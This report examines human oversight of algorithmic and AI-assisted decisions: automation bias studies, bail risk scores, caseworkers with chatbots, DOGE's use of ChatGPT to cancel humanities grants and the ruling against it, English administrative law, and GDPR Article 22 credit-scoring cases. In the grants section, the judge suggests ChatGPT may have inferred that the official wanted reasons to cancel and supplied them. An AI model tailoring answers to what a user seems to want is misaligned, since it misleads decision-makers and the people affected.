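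In the second experiment, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan name for some participants and a Dutch name for others. Participants relied on the low score more when the name was Moroccan, whether the score came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment used civil servants, who followed the algorithm less than the expert and did not show selective adherence. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after the childcare scandal made the news, which may have made officials unusually wary. Their design also measured only whether people trusted the algorithm more than an expert, so an official who approved everything from either source would have shown no automation bias.

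The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

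About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals were still as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. Those who worked alone somewhat favoured women. The fair program removed that preference, while the generic one led professionals to discriminate against women and also put Italians at a disadvantage.

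The professionals often went against the programs' grades. Even when a program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the program. They therefore reproduced some of the generic program's discrimination while ignoring much of its useful advice.

### Judges and risk scores

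In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a written promise to return or to demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk from age and criminal history, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested this system in a randomised trial.

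A bail judge's accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe how someone who had to post cash bail would have behaved without that condition. The researchers addressed this by showing the judge the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and withholding it in 943 others. Because the cases were chosen randomly, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no crime if released without cash bail. If the judge released more of those people without cash bail in one group, fewer people in that group must have faced it unnecessarily.

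The judge agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. Following the formula in every case would have been worse, because it recommended bail for too many people who would have committed no crime. The judge overrode some of those harsh recommendations, but would have treated most of the defendants who benefited the same way without the formula.

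In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges in another American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. The study covered 62 judges, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, so the successful group was about six people. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. The successful judges seem to have been better at picking out relevant facts that the algorithm had not used.

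The two studies concern different tools, courts and judges, so their findings don't contradict each other. Overrides can protect people in some courtrooms and harm them in others, and a law that merely requires overrides does not determine which will happen.

Judges may also follow a score because it protects them from criticism. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the algorithm recommended release. Albright compared Kentucky bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Public pressure does not necessarily correct this tendency. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just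 before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial barely changed.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and catches 30% of the errors, or 150, leaving 350. She wrongly reverses only 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, but that adds 190 new errors, so the total rises from 500 to 540.

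A human reviewer reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors she corrects and *r* the share of correct decisions she reverses, then *c* × *e* must be greater than *r* × (1 − *e*). If *c* is 15 times *r*, for example, review reduces errors only when the software's error rate is above 6.25%.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors after review |
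|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |

A reviewer who reduces the number of errors when the software is poor increases it when the software is good. An agency that improves its software therefore needs more careful reviewers, or it should show them fewer cases. If it can pick out 1,000 doubtful decisions that contain 300 of the 500 errors, the reviewer corrects 90 of those errors and wrongly changes 14 of the 700 correct decisions. This reduces the total number of errors to 424, and the reviewer checks only a tenth as many cases.

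Counting every error equally may also be wrong. If all 10,000 decisions are refusals, the reviewer restores benefits to 150 people who were entitled to them and pays 190 who were not. A legislature could reasonably accept that trade-off, especially if people can lose their homes after a wrongful refusal. It could not use the same argument to justify a reviewer who turns approvals into refusals.

### Caseworkers and language models

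Much of the older research concerned scores and simple recommendations. Language models can answer questions about almost any rule in fluent prose, and agencies have begun to give them to staff. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food aid rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so some caseworkers had a chatbot that was right 53% of the time and others had one that was always right.

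The caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, answered 76% correctly. They still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, even though the chatbot almost always showed them the right answer.

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions the researchers used to measure this, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. The effect was strongest on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not vary noticeably with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). Experience made little difference.

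On those 35 questions, the caseworkers corrected fewer than one in five wrong suggestions and rejected more than a quarter of the correct ones. Across the whole test, those whose chatbot was 80–93% accurate scored 73%, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. These results are poor evidence for relying on caseworkers to catch a chatbot's mistakes about the rules. They are also not enough to justify removing caseworkers from real cases, because every test question had one right answer and came with all the necessary facts, whereas a caseworker often has to find out what a client has left out.

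AI advice can also discourage people from admitting uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people in which the advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points. Higher stakes reduced that loss to about 13 points but did not restore people's willingness to say they didn't know. That willingness matters in a benefits office, because an official who admits she doesn't know can ask for another document.

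Wrong answers may be especially hard to catch when they sound plausible. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78% of a model's wrong answers and 67% of its correct ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary questions. They are more relevant to the unusual cases in which an agency most needs a human reviewer.

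### Hotline staff who noticed wrong scores

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score each report from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a relevant history. Researchers could not ethically have created this fault as an experiment, but it let them compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

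*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% of the others. The workers had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score did not reflect. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

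Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The tool marked some reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of all marked reports, which fell only to 57% for those the tool had marked by mistake. The difference shows some ability to detect errors. Some investigations of reports marked by mistake may have been justified for other reasons, since the tool's corrected score is only a prediction.

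De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did well, but they discussed possible reasons with county staff. The workers heard the call and had the access and time to look up the family's records themselves, so a missing entry in the tool did not hide the history from them. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, so it is unclear whether new staff who start with the tool will learn to read the records as well.

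The Allegheny County tool, like the Dutch childcare model, did not explain its scores. This may have helped, because although a list of reasons might have exposed the fault, workers who saw one might also have decided that they didn't need to check the records. The Dutch officials, by contrast, were under pressure to recover money.

### Time, information, authority and feedback

Disagreeing with a machine usually takes more effort than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction required extra work. Australia's home care software asks assessors for a reason when they use the override button. An agency that wants overrides could ask for a short reason whether the assessor accepts or rejects the result, so that agreeing is no quicker. A lower caseload can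 also help, though Kazim and Tomlinson cite evidence that people with too little to do check less carefully.

The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the machine. The Allegheny workers had the call and the original records. Explanations from the machine are a weaker substitute. Gaudeul and colleagues showed professionals how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but the professionals still passed on the generic program's bias. Arguments for more than one answer may work better. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. That result came from an exploratory analysis with an older model and needs confirmation.

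Legal authority to override an automated decision is of little use if using it harms a reviewer's career, and agency managers decide what happens to reviewers who override often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agencies tell reviewers clearly that they may override, and ensure that doing so does not count against them under targets for the number of cases they finish.

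Feedback is probably the condition that agencies most often neglect. A reviewer who never learns how her cases turned out cannot know whether her overrides help, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained of this. Training can include cases where the machine is known to be wrong. An agency could also slip such cases into ordinary work, both to teach the reviewer and to measure what share of the errors she catches. The feedback should explain why an error occurred, because people who see a machine fail without explanation may start to distrust it even where it is reliable.

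### Green's proposal to test oversight before use

Green (2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. The policies ranged from restrictions on solely automated decisions to requirements for "meaningful" human review. Green concluded that most research did not support the assumption that people could provide the oversight these policies required.

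He argued that such rules can be worse than useless because they make faulty tools acceptable. A legislator who is uneasy about an algorithm may approve it because an official will check every result. If the official cannot do this reliably, the tool's faults remain, and the agency and the vendor can blame her for missing them.

Green would place the main safeguard before an agency starts using an algorithm. An agency that wanted to use one in important decisions would have to explain in writing why it was suitable, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight worked and that the algorithm improved people's decisions. The agency would have to publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a democratic review. Promising that a human would check the algorithm would not justify using one that was untrustworthy or violated fundamental rights.

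A trial in Colorado suggests that this kind of testing is practical. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's labour department on a language model that drafts follow-up questions for disputed unemployment claims. Staff liked the model, and its results were better than those in old case files, so an agency that relied on either measure would have considered it a success. But when the researchers had staff work on real past claims in the same test environment, those with the model produced no better work than those without it and took about as long, although their work may have varied less from person to person.

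The trial tested whether software helped staff but did not test whether they caught its errors. An agency could test that with the same method by planting mistakes in the software's output. Green's rule would have required Australia's health department to show evidence from a test like this before it launched the home care algorithm.

The proposal has drawbacks. A long approval process for the tool that cleared Wisconsin's pandemic backlog of unemployment claims would have kept people waiting for money. A legislature could allow temporary emergency use of tools that can only approve claims. Agencies may also mislead the people who review their justifications, as Australian departments misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt. Test results from a tool's launch can also go out of date. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits,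 so agencies would need to repeat their tests.

Kazim and Tomlinson argue that an official who follows a score without thinking may fetter their discretion, ignore relevant considerations or fail to make proper inquiries. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, English courts had not applied these grounds to automation bias. An individual claimant would struggle to prove what an official was thinking, but evidence that reviewers missed most of the errors planted in a test could help show that human review was not a real safeguard.

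### A right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2020 that a general right to have a human decide one's case is not justified. Machines are more accurate than people at some tasks, so the right could give claimants worse decisions. Human officials also have biases and often cannot explain their own reasoning. Claimants can still supply evidence before a machine decides, and an agency can give reasons for its choice of system. Huq instead proposed an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would let courts address errors, discrimination and unfair procedures in the system itself.

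The experiments partly support him, because a reviewer can introduce errors into a good system's decisions. But the Dane County judge did better than the formula, so whether the argument from accuracy holds depends on the task and the tool.

One reply is based on dignity. Green accepts that a general right may be unwise but, citing the philosopher Reuben Binns, argues that some decisions need human judgement because they involve ethics and a person's particular circumstances. People also describe evaluation by an algorithm as dehumanising. Concern for dignity is a good reason to let someone explain her situation to a person who can act on what she says, but a much weaker reason to require an official she never meets to approve a score.

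Another reply is that somebody must answer for a decision that harms a person, and a program cannot. *Better Together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, includes accountability and empathy among the aspects of fairness that oversight should serve. But an official should answer only for what she understood and could influence, so it would be unfair to blame Australia's home care delegates for funding levels they are not allowed to change. The people who adopted a bad formula should answer for it, and this principle fits Green's proposal better than it fits a rule requiring another official to sign off.

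The strongest argument for human involvement is that it lets people contest decisions, though this mainly supports involving humans after the machine has decided. Appeals direct reviewers to people who have reason to think something went wrong, much as the agency in the earlier example sent its reviewer only doubtful decisions. Appellants can also bring evidence that the program could not consider. Buhle Sibya could have explained her mother's burial money if South Africa's rules had let an official hear her and pay the grant.

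## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In April 2025, two US government officials used ChatGPT to help cancel more than 1,400 research grants. There is no evidence that they rejected any of its answers. A federal judge later ruled the cancellations unlawful.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. Panels of experts assess each application. The agency's staff and a council of mostly private citizens then make recommendations, and the chair decides. NEH almost never took back a grant it had awarded. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, in which the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

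### Three weeks in spring 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for ideas and policies about including groups that have faced exclusion. He also set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office, to cut spending. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what DOGE staff did at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH).

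NEH staff first reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021, rating each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed humanities research before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

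Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications.

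ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Nobody tested this, and it answered no for some projects. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation. Most humanities work relates in some way to the culture or history of a group of people, and Fox had not asked how strong the connection was.

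Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets and combined them with the NEH staff's ratings. Nobody told Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons on the lists he received. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

Recipients got their letters between 1 and 3 April. Fox sent them from an address outside NEH's official email system, and McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature that appeared under his name. The letters said that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda and that the usual notice was impossible. They gave recipients no way to learn why DOGE had chosen their projects.

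### McMahon's ruling

The main claimants were three scholarly associations, led by the American Council of Learned Societies, and a writers' organisation, the Authors Guild. McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026 without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts.

McMahon held that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress gave NEH's powers over grants to its chair, and the President's own orders made DOGE an adviser to agency heads. In another case, government lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". But at NEH, Fox and Cavanaugh chose the grants and overruled the chair. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". He testified that he had made the final decisions, but he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

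The cancellations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NEH grants support scholars' own speech, and the government may not withdraw that support because it dislikes their views, although it may choose its own message and Congress may decline to fund a subject. McMahon found that the government had cancelled some grants because it associated them with DEI, and others because the Biden administration had awarded them. ChatGPT had mislabelled many projects, but the government still acted unlawfully by penalising what it took to be a project's viewpoint, even if the project was about repairing a house.

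McMahon's remaining ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule that official decisions based on race or religion need an exceptionally strong justification. ChatGPT had classified discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences as DEI, but not a war literature project with veterans in West Texas. In hundreds of other cases, the only reason it gave was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Fox defended these answers in his testimony. He agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

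The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any such classification. McMahon rejected this, because Fox had chosen the tool and written the question, and DOGE had adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI. She compared the government to a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a court filing. Under her ruling, AI-generated classifications count as the government's own when it adopts them as part of an official action.

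### An order that does not pay the grants

McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. She also found the case met the requirements for a class action, so the ruling can cover recipients who never sued.

Recipients may still have to sue again to get their money. Contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but cannot decide whether the cancellations violated the First Amendment. In 2025, McMahon declined for this reason to order NEH to pay out the grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. But she stopped the agency from committing the money to other projects while the case continued.

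The ruling also came too late for some recipients to follow their original plans. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant to write a book about a temple theft. Her grant would have ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

The government can still set new priorities for future grants within the law. When McMahon ruled, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. The American Council of Learned Societies had appealed in August 2025, after McMahon dismissed its wider claims about the dismantling of NEH.

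### How much depended on AI

Most of the ruling would have been the same if Fox had read every description himself. DOGE would still have lacked authority, and cancelling grants for their viewpoint would still have violated the First Amendment. Fox had also used race and sexual orientation as search terms before he turned to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT probably had less influence on which grants survived than its strange answers suggest. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40. It had marked 1,057 of all these grants as DEI, which ruled out keeping them. Of the other 460 or so, it cancelled about 420 anyway, so a "no" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant.

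ChatGPT mainly helped DOGE produce reasons quickly, providing a written answer for each of more than a thousand grant descriptions in about three weeks. Those answers later helped the claimants, especially on equal protection. An official who skimmed the same list might have treated the two veterans' projects just as unequally without recording why.

McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were also arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear that claim, and the claimants did not need it to win. Her ruling therefore does not establish how carefully an agency must check a language model's output when the agency has the power to decide and applies a lawful criterion.

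### The duty to inquire in English law

English courts could approach that question through the duty to inquire, which comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with non-selective comprehensive schools, but a newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

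The minister lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court, in a case reported in 1977. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the threat by teachers but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

Courts apply this duty leniently. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that an authority decides for itself how far to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, so officials may lawfully skip an inquiry even if it would have been sensible to make it. But the more discretion an official has, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

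Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on a software recommendation must inquire into the software as well as the individual case, and must have a reasonable basis for thinking that the software suits the decision and gives reliable results. This duty would help people who are not covered by the special safeguards for automated decisions in Britain's 2025 data legislation, which do not apply where a human is meaningfully involved. A year earlier, Sales had suggested more narrowly that the duty to inquire could require an authority to examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses.

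An English minister who copied DOGE's method would probably fail even the lenient test, because he would have left the key term in his question undefined and relied on the answers without checking any of them. Checking a random sample takes much less work than reading every application. If a tool classifies 1,000 grants, and experts who read 50 randomly chosen applications disagree with it on 20, about 400 of its answers are probably wrong.

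Paul Craig, who wrote the textbook *Administrative Law*, thinks the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He questions whether the ordinary rationality standard is enough, and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible, because an authority that relies more on a tool needs to know more about it to decide rationally.

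Under either approach, a court would rule against an authority that had checked nothing. The results could differ if the authority had read only the vendor's accuracy figures. A judge might consider that inadequate but not irrational, whereas under closer review she could ask whether the figures came from cases like the claimant's. Craig has the better argument for decisions about someone's income or liberty. Officials often fail to notice when a tool is wrong in an individual case, so testing it before use may be the most effective check.

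### Proving what officials did

A claimant also has to show what the official failed to check, and in the grants case this depended on access to documents. The government first gave McMahon 27 documents as its full record, none of which revealed the use of ChatGPT. She ordered it to supply the missing documents, and it produced about 3,700 more.

The new evidence changed the result on one of the main issues, whether DOGE had acted without authority. When the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) first ruled, on 25 July 2025, McMahon was not persuaded that the claimants were likely to show that it had. They later won on that point with the help of internal emails and sworn testimony from Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald. Some messages were lost because officials had used the messaging app Signal with automatic deletion. McMahon refused to penalise the government, since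 the claimants had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to hide them.

An English claimant would find such evidence harder to get. Sales explained that in judicial review, English courts rarely order disclosure and do not normally hear oral evidence. A lawyer would therefore probably not have been able to question Fox. The courts usually admit expert evidence only when they need it to understand a technical matter. Sales expects cases about software to require more expert evidence, and sometimes cross-examination of the experts, which will make these cases slower and more expensive.

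He also wants the duty of candour to apply before a case begins, because a claimant needs to know how a system works to show that she has an arguable claim. This would help if the authority is honest and knows what its staff did, but it would help less in a case like this one, where the head of NEH did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT.

Courts distrust reasons an official adds after someone challenges a decision, because she may be defending the decision instead of explaining it. Sales thinks judges could be somewhat more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, since software often cannot supply them immediately. But he wants judges to examine those reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the result herself.

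Language models make even reasons written at the time of a decision less reliable as evidence. Fox had ChatGPT's reasons before he sent the letters, but he had requested them while looking for more grants to cancel. When a program can write a plausible reason for almost any decision within seconds, a judge needs to know both when the reason was written and whether an official considered it.

### Using AI to scrutinise government

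*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could make government easier to check. Agencies need experts to deal with complex problems, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to follow their decisions. American law has responded by requiring records, reasons and disclosure, but these requirements have become a burden too. For example, the US environmental regulator took three years to change one air pollution limit. It had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation.

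In Caputo's account, recent Supreme Court rulings try to restore control by moving power from agencies to judges, Congress and the President, at the cost of expertise. AI could allow agencies to keep their expertise, because it would help outsiders search a large record cheaply and find the assumptions behind a decision. The new "settlement" would be a set of legal rules to make this work:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, versions, tests and monitoring.
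- If an update to a model amounted to a change in the rule it applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards, instead of deferring to their expertise in general.

The grants case partly supports this argument. McMahon could compare the two veterans' projects because Fox's spreadsheets preserved the descriptions and ChatGPT's answers. If DOGE had also recorded the version of the model, an expert could have removed the word "Chinese" from one description and asked the question again several times, a test that nobody can run on a human official's past decision.

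An audit of the tool might have exposed the unequal treatment of the veterans, since Caputo's standards would cover fairness as well as accuracy. But it would not have made the cancellations lawful, because DOGE lacked the authority to cancel the grants, and cancelling them for DEI would have violated the First Amendment even if the model had identified DEI perfectly.

A dossier also works only if officials admit that they are using AI. Courts could encourage disclosure by setting aside AI-assisted decisions that have no dossier, though they would sometimes overturn a sound decision because of missing paperwork. Such a rule could affect many programmes, since US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

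### Dates and losses

The courts acted much faster here than in the Robodebt or Dutch childcare cases. Both groups of claimants sued within six weeks of the letters. They obtained a temporary order in less than four months and a final ruling in 13 months. They relied on the Constitution and a 1965 law, so they did not have to wait for legislation on AI.

The grant recipients were also unusually well placed to sue. DOGE sent more than a thousand of them nearly the same letter within three days, so it obviously had not considered each project separately. Many recipients also belonged to national associations that could bring a case for them. A benefit claimant who receives a single wrong decision usually has neither advantage.

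The cancelled grants were worth more than $100 million, or roughly $70,000 each. DOGE publicly claimed savings of $163 million. Neither figure includes the income that recipients gave up to do the work. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had to take leave from her teaching job to receive her $60,000 grant, and DOGE cancelled the rest of the grant three months into the year.

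## Credit scores and Uber drivers under European law

The English duty to inquire applies only to public bodies. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits solely automated decisions, and people can invoke it when a bank refuses them a loan or a taxi app stops sending them passengers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for breaking Article 22, because its software had suspended drivers without any human involvement between 2018 and 2022.

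### Article 22, element by element

Biber traces the rule to a 1978 French data protection law. It barred judges from assessing someone's behaviour on the basis of a computer-generated profile, but allowed officials and companies to use one as long as it was not the only basis for their decision. The EU's 1995 data protection directive then required every member state to limit solely automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied in its place since May 2018.

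Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Suppose Elena applies for a €5,000 loan on a bank's website, and the bank refuses her within two seconds.

The bank's refusal is obviously a decision, but it is less clear whether an earlier step, such as the credit score the bank bought from another company, also counts as one.

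The refusal is solely automated if no employee looked at Elena's application. If an employee clicked "confirm", it may still be solely automated, depending on what he was able to do and what he did. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement counts only if it comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and a symbolic check is not enough.

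A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement as examples of decisions that Article 22 covers. According to Biber, Amsterdam's appeal court decided that the article also covered software that assigned rides to drivers and calculated prices. Article 22 generally doesn't cover software that only chooses which advertisement someone sees, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out.

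A company or public body may still make a solely automated decision with significant effects in three situations:

- the decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

The first exception depends on how strictly a court reads "necessary". A bank with thousands of applications a day may need software to answer quickly, but its staff could often review the refusals. The third exception is doubtful in Elena's case, because consent under the GDPR must be freely given and she may have no other way to apply.

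If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, it must at least let her have a person intervene, express her view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

Although Article 22 is worded as a "right", the EU's highest court agreed with its adviser Priit Pikamäe, in its first case on the article, that it is a general prohibition. The prohibition doesn't depend on a customer objecting to a bank's automated refusal, so it also protects people who don't know they can object. In a Dutch survey published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

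### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

That first case came from Germany. SCHUFA, a private company, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay, on the assumption that she will behave like other people with similar characteristics. The case is known by the claimant's initials, OQ. She failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because it considered them trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

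OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint 20 months later, and OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), explains what troubled the Wiesbaden judges. If only the lender made a decision, it would owe OQ an explanation of a score it had not calculated and did not understand, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so.

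In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract. The ruling relied on a finding, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a poor SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU took this description of lenders' behaviour from the Wiesbaden court.

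In other cases judges will have to decide how heavily a lender relied on a score, and the refusal rate alone can mislead them. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores. If 900 of the people refused also earned too little to repay the loan, the score made a difference to only 50. A judge could learn more by having the bank rerun its old applications with only the score changed and count how many decisions change.

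The ruling makes it harder for companies to escape Article 22 by dividing one decision between them. It could also affect public bodies that buy risk scores, if their officials almost always follow the scores. The Dutch childcare model would be a harder case, because a high score led an official to examine the file but did not determine her conclusion.

Credit scoring remains legal under some conditions. The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had already doubted that it did, because the German provision regulated how companies use scores but not how they create them. Other authorities have since applied Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025. Two months later, a German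 administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

A phone company refused to give an Austrian woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she could not tell from the score alone why the company had refused her.

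A court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had assessed her. The company gave only a limited explanation, citing trade secrecy, and Vienna's city council had to enforce the order, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*. The dispute eventually reached the CJEU.

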